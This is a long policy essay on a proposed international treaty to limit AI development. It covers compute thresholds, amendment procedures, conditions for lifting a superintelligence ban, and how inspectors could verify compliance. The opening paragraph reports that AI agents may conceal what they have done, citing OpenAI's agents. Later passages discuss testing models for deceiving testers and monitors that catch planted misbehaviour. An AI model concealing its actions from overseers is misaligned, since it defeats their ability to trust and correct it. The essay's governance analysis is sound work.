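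Developers have reasons to hide embarrassing incidents. The United States dealt with a similar problem in aviation by creating a confidential reporting system in 1976. NASA runs it instead of the regulator, the FAA, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. An AI version could protect employees and companies that report near misses, though it shouldn't excuse deliberate violations. This protection won't help if nobody notices the incident, and AI incidents can be harder to notice than plane crashes because an AI agent may conceal what it has done, as OpenAI's agents tried to do.

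Another objection is that companies may follow procedures without becoming safer. An executive can sign a form without reading it, and a review team can learn to approve whatever the company wants. ICAO's audits suggest that governments have the most trouble with the most important step, fixing the problems they find. AI auditors should therefore choose a few past incidents and check what the company changed afterward, instead of only confirming that it has a policy.

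These standards are worth adopting now because inspectors can apply them and few depend on unsolved scientific problems. A country could require secure data centers, prompt incident reports and independent review, and an international organization could certify that the country enforced these requirements. But a developer could meet them all and still train a model that nobody could control. They are suitable for models too weak to cause a catastrophe. For more capable models, regulators would also need evidence that people could keep control, and no one yet knows how to provide it.

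## Changing a limit, and deciding when a ban may end

A treaty could enforce a compute limit long before scientists have reliable safety tests. But a fixed limit protects people less each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation.

### How a compute limit ages

Both MIRI drafts set the upper limit for a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, matching today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in three years would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, it would take only 10²⁴ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is below 10²² FLOP, the level at which governments must report a run to the treaty's inspectors.

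The table shows the compute needed to match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model at three rates, which span the range given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until it reaches the reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
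| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 years |

At full speed, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, four weeks for 3.7 × 10²², and three and a half days for 4.6 × 10²¹. Chips are also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year as it did the year before. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in methods, that would cut the cost of a $1 million training run to about $17,000 in three years.

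The sixfold rate is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale. Models from the same family share their training methods, so comparing large and small ones shows how much compute alone contributes. The researchers attributed the remaining progress across the industry to better methods. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, and the results ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. At the fiftyfold rate, the model in the example would reach the reporting line in 14 months.

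Progress may be slower for the small runs that matter most to inspectors. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. But progress may also be speeding up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how badly OpenAI's models predict computer code after their initial training, a measure called loss. Since early 2026, the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute also reduces loss, so the faster fall doesn't directly measure better methods, but it is a good reason not to assume a constant rate of progress.

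MIRI proposes restricting the research that produces better methods. Without such restrictions, Scher and colleagues argue, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters until ordinary home computers became dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden advances. Steady progress would give governments years of warning, but one invention as important as the transformer could use up about two years of the safety margin at once.

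Restrictions on new research would not remove the methods companies already know. Leading developers keep their best methods secret, so a leak after the treaty began could have the same effect as a new discovery. The agency draft therefore allows for tests of models trained within the limits, to help decide whether the limits should change. These tests would give some warning while dangerous runs were still large enough to report. If a dangerous run needed less than 10²² FLOP, the agency might never see the model.

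### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

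On LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of the models, not all, so the strongest may have used more compute.

The figures weaken the case for high limits more than for low ones. Laws in California and New York define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Stauffacher's treaty would use a level between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. Most of the year's Claude models would fall below these thresholds. Anthropic has argued since June for a legal threshold of 10²⁵, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The MIRI limit is a tenth of that, so it would have stopped a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

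Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also use it for experiments and to generate training data. A treaty that counted only the compute used in the final training run would leave out these other uses.

Some researchers would rather limit a measure of the model itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A loss limit would go out of date more slowly than a compute limit, because a better training method lowers the loss and brings the model closer to the limit.

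Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and receive rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, compared with 149 for o3. A loss limit could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that companies also divide text into pieces of different sizes, which makes their loss figures hard to compare. For now, a treaty would do better to keep a compute limit and use loss and capability tests as evidence for lowering that limit.

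### Amendments, silent consent and emergency orders

A full treaty amendment is the slowest way to change a limit. Article XIV of the agency draft, as published by If Anyone Builds It, lets any member state propose one, but a third of the members must support considering it and every member must accept it. If the executive council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a member rejects it within 90 days, so a single government can still block it.

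Treaty amendments are slow even when the rules for adopting them are easier. In 2005, governments agreed to strengthen a treaty on the protection of nuclear material. The change needed ratification by two-thirds of the member states and took effect in 2016, almost 11 years later. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of more than 100,000 in that time. Both MIRI drafts sensibly reserve amendments for fundamental matters and let officials change the numerical limits by faster procedures.

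The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had a similar problem with its 1960 treaty on safety at sea. Technical changes took effect only after two-thirds of the member states formally accepted them, and none of the changes governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever got enough acceptances.

The 1974 version of the treaty therefore introduced tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as consent. After a two-thirds vote in the IMO's safety committee, a technical change takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the member states object, or states whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. If the change takes effect, a state that objected is still exempt from it.

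Tacit acceptance can work quickly by treaty standards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments negotiated new security rules for ships and ports. They adopted them in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004. But the procedure doesn't help if governments can't agree to adopt a change. In October 2025, IMO members voted 57 to 49 to postpone for a year a decision on charging ships for greenhouse gas emissions. The United States had threatened the plan's supporters with sanctions, visa restrictions and port fees.

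An AI treaty could count silence as consent without exempting states that object, as the Montreal Protocol does for adjustments. Its drafters should be careful about copying the tonnage rule, because if states with half of the leading AI computing power could block a change, the United States could block any change on its own.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change to the lists of chemicals that the OPCW's executive council recommends is also approved if no member country objects within 90 days. A single objection sends the proposal to the full conference. In October 2018, seven months after the Salisbury attack, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of Novichok agents. The council recommended the proposal by consensus in January 2019, but Russia, which had a rival proposal, objected within the 90 days.

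The conference adopted the original proposal and most of Russia's by consensus in November 2019. The listings took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack. They were the first additions to the lists since the convention began in 1997. The objection delayed the listings but did not permanently block them, because the conference could still decide.

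An emergency declaration can be much faster because one official makes it. In June 2022, a committee advised the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, not to declare mpox an international emergency, and he followed the advice. The committee met again on 21 July, when nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Tedros declared an emergency two days later. By then, countries had reported more than 16,000 cases, up from about 3,000 a month earlier. Under international health rules, the director-general must consider the committee's advice but makes the final decision.

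Governments could tolerate this partly because the declaration required little of them. It let Tedros issue recommendations, which governments could ignore and which expired after three months unless renewed. An emergency change under the MIRI drafts would bind governments from the first day, and no expert committee would have to meet first.

| Procedure | Effect of a government's silence | Who can stop the change | Time taken in the example |
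|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the nuclear material treaty | Delays the change | More than a third of member states, by not ratifying | Almost 11 years from adoption to effect |
| IMO tacit acceptance | Counts as consent | More than a third of member states, or those with half the tonnage | 19 months from adoption to effect |
| Change to the chemical weapons lists | Counts as consent | The conference, after any member objects | 20 months from proposal to effect |
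| WHO emergency declaration | None | Nobody except the director-general | Two days after the committee met |

A treaty could also make the compute limit fall automatically, perhaps to a third of its previous level each year, unless the council voted to stop it. If governments couldn't agree, the limit would tighten instead of becoming outdated. If methods improved more slowly than expected, the falling limit would block harmless work until the council acted. A sudden discovery could also leave the scheduled limit too high, so the treaty would still need an emergency power.

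### A dangerous new training method

Suppose a new training method makes runs of 3 × 10²³ FLOP dangerous. Such runs are below the upper limit in both MIRI drafts but large enough that governments must report them. A developer uses the method with official approval, and tests then show that the model has alarming abilities.

Under the agency draft, the International Superintelligence Agency could immediately pause all similar runs, not only the one it had tested. The director-general could also lower the upper limit the same day, for example to 10²³ FLOP. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could still complete a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP in about seven months at full speed, so the director-general could reduce the maximum size of unmonitored clusters to four chips. The same run would then take almost two and a half years.

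These emergency changes would lapse after 30 days, and the limit would return to 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the council voted to approve them. If all 15 members voted, eight could keep the lower limit even if the United States and China both opposed it.

A large data center running ten thousand leading chips at full speed could then complete a dangerous run in just over eight hours. The agency could partly guard against this by keeping the pause in place or extending its review of newly reported runs. But a government could appeal a long delay to the council, which would already have declined to keep the lower limit.

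The coalition draft might stop the method earlier, because developers couldn't legally use it in runs this large until the Coalition Technical Body added it to the approved list. In this example, the body must have already approved the method before anyone understood the danger. It could then remove the method from the list, pause the runs and lower the limit, but either power could veto any of these steps.

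Suppose an American company relies on the method, and the United States opposes the lower limit. The United States could end the emergency change by vetoing it or by withholding approval after 30 days. It could also veto the same limit if the director-general proposed it as an ordinary change.

However, the American company would still need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for each run above 10²² FLOP. China could therefore block the company's runs one at a time even after losing the argument over the limit. The United States could respond by refusing harmless Chinese runs, and approvals might stop altogether. That would be safe, but it would block harmless runs and could give both governments a reason to leave the agreement. The greater danger is that both powers want to use the method and approve it, since no other country could stop them.

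Neither draft specifies whether the director-general may renew an emergency change by issuing it again on day 31. If renewal is allowed, one official could keep a limit in place indefinitely without the council's approval. A treaty should either forbid renewal or allow it once, and independent scientists should have to publish an opinion on the evidence during that renewal.

### Conditions for ending the prohibition

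In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed it. The conditions for lifting the ban are "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement names nobody to certify that either has been met.

Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions but leave them open to debate. Researchers might need a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. World leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration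 of power.

The treaty texts contain no procedure for carrying out these suggestions. The agency draft has no end date and calls for a review conference every three years. Removing its general ban on superintelligence would take an amendment, which a single member state could block indefinitely.

But governments could weaken the ban without an amendment. The same council majority that can lower the compute limit can raise it. If the director-general proposed it, eight governments could raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP while the general ban stayed in the text. Runs below the new limit would no longer automatically count as attempts to build superintelligence. A treaty should therefore require a much larger majority to raise the limit than to lower it, and should forbid the director-general from raising it by emergency order.

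Someone independent of both the developers and the director-general should certify that the scientific condition for ending a ban has been met. A standing scientific committee would be better suited to this than a survey, because its members could examine secret evidence and question the researchers. A survey could still show whether the committee's view was unusual among AI researchers. If 38% of them still saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, as in the 2023 survey, a simple majority might favor lifting the ban, but few people would say there was a broad consensus.

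Biologists have ended a research moratorium before. In 1974, leading scientists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, most participants agreed that work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Researchers later tested one of the feared scenarios by putting a virus's DNA into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The results suggested little danger, which helped justify looser rules.

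AI researchers can't test the worst case this way, since building a superintelligence to test its safety could itself cause the disaster. They could test their understanding in smaller steps, by predicting before each increase in the compute limit how the larger models would behave, including when the models would try to deceive their testers. The committee would recommend another increase only if the predictions proved accurate. This would produce the kind of record that Scher and colleagues want, but they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure, so success with weaker models would be incomplete evidence.

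Pachocki's proposal is more specific: before crossing a limit, developers would have to reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of checking a model's written reasoning. Scientists could test whether a new monitor caught planted examples of bad behavior. Passing that test might justify a somewhat more capable model, but it would be weak evidence that people could control a superintelligence.

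A dissenting minority should be able to delay an irreversible mistake. For example, a committee of 20 could need 16 votes to certify that the scientific condition had been met, so five dissenters could block it. The treaty could require them to publish their reasons and name the evidence that would change their minds. Researchers would then try to produce that evidence, and the committee would vote again. Members who thought no evidence could be enough would be making a judgment about acceptable risk, which belongs to governments. To keep such members from blocking every vote, governments could ask the committee to judge specific technical claims and then decide for themselves whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

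Public support is no easier to certify. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. A condition requiring worldwide support would need comparable evidence from many countries, including some where people can't safely criticize their government. Votes in national legislatures would be easier to verify but might not reflect what the public wants. A treaty could require both legislative approval and independent polls, with the questions and the required level of support fixed in advance.

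A ban could also end before anyone meets these conditions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may come to fear a rival's secret project more than the danger of building superintelligence themselves. Such a government could leave on 12 months' notice under the agency draft, whatever the scientists had concluded.

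## Checking compliance

A government that fears a rival's secret project needs evidence about what the rival is doing. Treaty organizations check compliance in five steps: a state declares its facilities, the organization monitors them, analysts compare the results with other information, inspectors visit suspicious sites, and someone decides whether the state has complied. Technical staff can do much of the work in the first four steps, but governments control what the staff see and usually make the final decision themselves.

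### From declaration to finding

Suppose a country declares a single data center with 20,000 AI chips. The organization's staff can visit the building, count the chips and check their serial numbers. But they can't tell from the declaration whether the country has a second data center, because the government decides what to declare.

Monitoring would show how heavily the declared chips are used. Meters can record electricity use and cameras can show whether anyone moves the machines, but the government has to agree to each instrument.

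Analysts then look for gaps. If manufacturers' records show that the country bought 26,000 chips but only 20,000 are accounted for, the other 6,000 may be broken, in a warehouse or running in secret. Satellite images or intercepted messages might explain where they went, but national intelligence agencies hold that material and decide whether to share it.

Inspectors can establish what is in a suspicious building on the day they enter it. If they found 6,000 H100s there and proof that the chips had run for three months, they could calculate that the chips had performed at most 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 46 times the upper limit in the MIRI drafts. They would need the site's records to tell whether the chips had trained an AI model or done other work, such as weather forecasting. Even then, they might not know whether the government had approved the work or a company had deceived it. Existing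 treaties leave other governments to decide whether a government has complied.

### Nuclear material and nuclear tests

IAEA inspectors check declarations of uranium and plutonium by measuring the material and comparing it with the plant's accounts. They can do this because nuclear material can be weighed, and the agency knows roughly how much it takes to make a bomb (its figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms). Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

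The inspectors report to the agency's 35-state board. Thirteen of the board's seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the general conference elects the other 22 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The agency can't punish anyone itself, but the board can refer a case to the UN Security Council if it concludes that a state has broken its obligations.

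Material accounts don't reveal a plant that a government never declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons program. An opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. The stronger inspection rules of 1997 let inspectors look for undeclared material and interview operators, but the agency still depends heavily on tips from governments.

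The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty gives its technical staff an even narrower role. The treaty's organization in Vienna collects data from a worldwide network of stations that record shock waves in the ground, sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The staff locate each event and send the data and their analysis to member states, which judge whether the event was a nuclear explosion. When North Korea tested a bomb in September 2017, the organization reported the time, place and size of the event.

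Sharing the data widely lets a country without spy satellites check a great power's accusation for itself. But the organization can't carry out inspections until the treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by the United States, China and several other countries that have not ratified it. Even then, an inspection would need the approval of 30 of the 51 states on the organization's council.

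Member states could also ask one another to explain a suspicious event before requesting an inspection. Open Nuclear Network (2024) warned that this stage could be misused if states don't agree beforehand on how to use it. For instance, a government might harass a rival with repeated questions, or answer slowly to gain time.

AI training produces no signal as distinctive as the shock wave from a bomb. It uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so does a data center that streams films. An international AI organization would therefore need instruments inside or next to the data centers, and companies would strongly resist sending the readings to every member state.

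### The inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection rules of the three on paper. Besides routine visits to declared plants, it allows challenge inspections, in which one member state demands a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another. Under *Article IX*, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the executive council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

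Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes from the 41-member council. The accuser and the accused can't vote. If both have seats, only 39 members can vote, so nine abstentions are enough for the inspection to go ahead. The inspectors later report the facts to all member states, and the council considers whether the accused broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection.

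The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X* allows inspectors to land with as little as 12 hours' notice, but the procedure can then take up to 192 hours, or eight days, to produce preliminary findings, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), which the US Commerce Department wrote for American companies. Once the inspectors land, the host can take up to 36 hours to bring them to the site and, if the two sides disagree about its boundaries, up to 108 hours after landing to let them inside. The inspection itself can last another 84 hours.

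No member state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have asked for other kinds of mission, including ones to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. After the Salisbury attack, Britain invited OPCW experts to identify the nerve agent. The host usually wants the help, so these missions are much less confrontational than challenge inspections, but they are also unlikely to uncover a weapons factory that the host is hiding.

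Several features of the procedure discourage its use. An accuser has to explain its evidence, which could expose a spy or reveal how good its satellites are. If the accused moves the material before inspectors get in, it can claim to have been cleared. If the council decides the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs. The accused may also demand an inspection in return.

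The United States has protected itself against that last possibility. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter an American facility. The 1998 law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right. Other governments are unlikely to allow more access.

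*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a case where such an inspection seemed appropriate. In April 2018, the United States and its allies fired missiles at sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Paul Walker, an arms control specialist at Green Cross International, asked why the US hadn't requested an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. One plausible answer is that a government with such precise intelligence may not want to share it or give the other side several days' warning.

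The right to inspect may still deter some cheating, since a government planning a secret factory can't rule out an inspection. The lack of requests doesn't show whether the right has this effect, but after 28 years without one, any deterrent is probably weak.

The OPCW's staff can't fill the gap. In October 2025, the director-general reminded the council that the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" and can only respond to requests, according to the OPCW. The secretariat might also struggle to respond quickly. The OPCW reported that, by May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not named the airports or other entry points for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies for inspection teams. Inspectors can normally serve for only seven years, so the organization keeps losing experienced people, although it can now rehire some.

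The latest problem is funding. Deutsch (2026) reported in November, in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States hadn't paid its share. Under MIRI's agency draft, all member states would pay according to a scale based on the UN's. Under the coalition draft, only council members would fund the regular budget, so at first the United States or China could cripple the inspectorate by withholding its contribution.

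### Counting and tracking chips

An AI treaty could begin with a register of chips. The coalition draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it to a declared facility if necessary, and report its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers and the connections between them. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction.

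Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a shared facility and use it remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

Inspectors can confirm that the chips on the register exist. To find unregistered chips, they would compare the register with production and sales records. This is easier because few companies make the important parts. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. The coalition's staff would follow each new chip from the factory to its data center. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

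Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor this supply chain now, though with caveats. For instance, China is building its own supply chain, and foreign inspectors would need access to it. Chips sold before the treaty are a bigger problem because buyers have already resold, moved or smuggled some of them. Police and tax officials could trace many of these chips through sales records and interviews with technicians, but only if their government wanted them to.

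### Monitoring what the chips do

A declared data center could be running an old chatbot for customers, which the drafts allow, or training a forbidden model. Inspectors would need to tell these apart without reading every customer's messages.

One way to make conventional large-scale training impractical while leaving a chatbot working is for inspectors to put slow cables between small groups of chips. Thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange updates to its internal numbers, but a small group can answer users' questions without much contact with the others. This distinction is becoming less clear because in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

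Inspectors could also re-run declared work. The operator would save copies of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the computation from one copy to the next, and check that the results matched, apart from small rounding differences. Suppose a company divided a run into 10,000 intervals and lied about 5% of them. If inspectors re-ran 60 intervals, they would have about a 95% chance of including at least one the company lied about, while repeating only 0.6% of the work.

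Re-running work checks only what the company declared. If the company secretly used half its chips for something else, every declared interval could still match. Inspectors would also need meters or other instruments to show that the declared work accounted for all the chips' activity.

Security features built into the chips could eventually do much of this remotely. They might report what a chip was doing, or turn it off if its owner blocked the checks. The technology isn't ready for rival governments to rely on. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and co-authors that it would take two to five years to develop features able to withstand a skilled government cheating in secret. Weaker versions might take months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so they still estimated two to five years from then. They hope that adding such features to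 existing chips would take another one or two years.

In a 2025 study that Scher and colleagues cite, Mauricio Baker and co-authors described six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs, but found that the technical layers still needed serious research.

Until the technology improves, the coalition would rely on inspectors who stay at the data centers. If they couldn't verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to turn the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This would work today, but it could be very expensive for the owner.

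Monitoring how people use finished models would be harder still. Companies already look for users who ask for help with biological weapons, but it is unclear how many they miss. The drafters weren't very worried about this in August 2025 because existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption no longer holds, since Anthropic estimated that its Claude model led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. A treaty signed now would have to provide for monitoring AI systems that do restricted research as well as chips that train new models.

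### Researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

A ban on research can't rely on counting chips, because someone can have an important idea using only a notebook. Both MIRI drafts therefore suggest monitoring people by interviewing researchers who used to work on restricted subjects or now work on related ones, tracking where they are employed, and placing auditors inside high-risk organizations.

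The number of people to monitor might be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to their progress. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge. Inspectors could realistically get to know the companies' technical staff, but they would have little chance of noticing an unknown student with a good idea.

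The details raise serious civil liberties questions. *Article IX* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests monitoring researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs, which the coalition draft leaves out. In the coalition draft, American and Chinese officials conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government may sit in to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher from foreign bullying, but few people will report their government's secret laboratory while one of its officials is listening.

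Governments could also pay AI researchers who lose their jobs under a treaty, since they might otherwise be tempted to join a secret project. An international center founded in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. Matching AI researchers' salaries would cost far more.

Whistleblowers may be the best source on projects that inspectors can't see. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, which had gone undetected under the treaty banning such weapons. That treaty has no inspectors. Under both MIRI drafts, whistleblowers could report violations anonymously, secrecy clauses in their contracts would be void, and member states would have to offer them and their families asylum. These protections would help an engineer in a closed military town less than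 one who could get abroad.

Intelligence agencies would supply much of the remaining information about compliance. Article X in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have each member state use satellites and other surveillance within international law, and would forbid members to interfere with one another's surveillance or deliberately hide from it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar rules in 1972.

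Intelligence can be wrong, though, and a government can present it selectively to suit its own interests. The staff of a treaty organization should check each tip against the chip register, electricity records and commercial satellite images before a council acts on it. A scientific committee could review that analysis and state how confident it was. The committee would need to see enough of the underlying evidence to judge whether there was another explanation, but it wouldn't need to know the source's identity.

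### What 16 chips can do

The largest cluster that the MIRI drafts leave unmonitored has 16 H100s. At 990 trillion operations a second each, they reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days.

The table gives the times for this cluster and larger ones at full use. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' opinion on how easily governments could find the clusters.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Ease of finding |
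|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | Becoming difficult |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |

A cluster running at half speed would take twice as long, but H100s work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume both half speed and 8-bit numbers, which gives the same times as the table. Newer chips don't change the results, because the drafts measure a cluster by its power, not its number of chips.

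The treaty relies on honesty to enforce the reporting line of 10²² FLOP outside declared facilities, because anyone with 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could pass it in about a week without an inspector noticing. The drafters accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to run such a cluster for a week by accident.

The 10²³ limit on post-training has the weakest protection. A small company could download a powerful model and retrain it past the limit in ten weeks without attracting attention. Scher and colleagues say that the treaty might have to monitor every cluster larger than eight H100s, but that would only stretch the work to about five months. To make it take two years, the treaty would have to monitor any cluster with two or more H100s. Governments probably can't do that, so they would have to depend on informants.

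Small clusters are much less of a threat to the 10²⁴ limit. A forbidden run would take them two years, which is a long time to keep a secret, and a developer would usually prefer to use more chips. A hidden site with about 1,000 chips is the greater danger. The chips would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, governments might not find the site, and it could finish a forbidden run in 12 days.

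### Inspecting a suspected AI site

If intelligence or a whistleblower pointed to such a site, both MIRI drafts would allow a challenge inspection. They borrow the idea from the chemical weapons treaty but change its most important rule, which is that an inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's council stops it. Under either draft, an inspection would need council approval.

| Rule | OPCW | Agency draft | Coalition draft |
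|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process | A member state | A member state or the council | A member state or the council |
| Council's decision | Three-quarters needed to stop an inspection | Majority needed to approve one | Every council member must approve |
| Can the accused state vote? | No | Yes, if it is on the council | Yes, if it is on the council |
| Who chooses the inspectors | Director-general | Both sides approve the team | Both sides approve the team |
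| Access | Up to 108 hours after inspectors land | Within 24 hours of the council's call | Within 24 hours of the council's call |
| Yearly limit for each state | None | 20 | 20 |

Article III of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let eight of the agency's 15 council members send inspectors to the United States or China even if that country voted no. If every member voted, the accused country would need seven other members to vote with it to block an inspection. At the OPCW, it would need 31 other governments.

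The coalition draft lets a leading power block an inspection of itself, because both council members must approve an inspection and nothing in the text stops a member from voting on its own case. Either member could also protect an ally. If Japan suspected a secret data center in Nevada, it could ask for an inspection, but the United States could block it by voting no.

Scher and colleagues don't expect either country to rely on these inspections alone. American and Chinese inspectors would already be present at declared training sites, and each country would also use its own intelligence agencies to verify compliance. A veto would also be informative, since China would probably look harder at a site that the United States refused to open. But a veto wouldn't prove a violation, and a government that had to act on suspicion might assume the worst.

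In a council of two, excluding the accused from the vote would let the accuser decide alone, so each power could inspect the other whenever it liked, up to 20 times a year. That may be the best rule for them. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, similarly let each side make up to 18 inspections a year without asking a council. The yearly limit prevented harassment, and neither government had to prove its suspicions first. But the arrangement lasted only as long as relations allowed. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and it suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

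The MIRI drafts improve on the OPCW. The council can propose an inspection based on its own analysts' work, so no government has to make the accusation, and inspectors get in sooner. But the accused government must approve the inspection team and could delay the inspection by rejecting names. To prevent this, the drafts would have the technical staff keep lists of approved inspectors.

Even 24 hours may be too long. In that time, a site with about 12,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and any site could delete its records. Chemical inspectors can sample soil, air and waste water to look for traces of a nerve agent, but a thoroughly erased model leaves no comparable traces. A large model also fits on a pocket-sized drive. Both AI drafts let inspectors search people leaving a site, which the chemical treaty doesn't allow. Neither draft mentions cutting the site's internet connection,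 though that would be just as important.

### Trade secrets and military sites

Companies and armies have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a method of verifying compliance with the ban on biological weapons because it might have exposed companies' proprietary information. AI companies would have at least as much to lose, since an inspector who understood their training code could leave with a valuable idea without copying any files.

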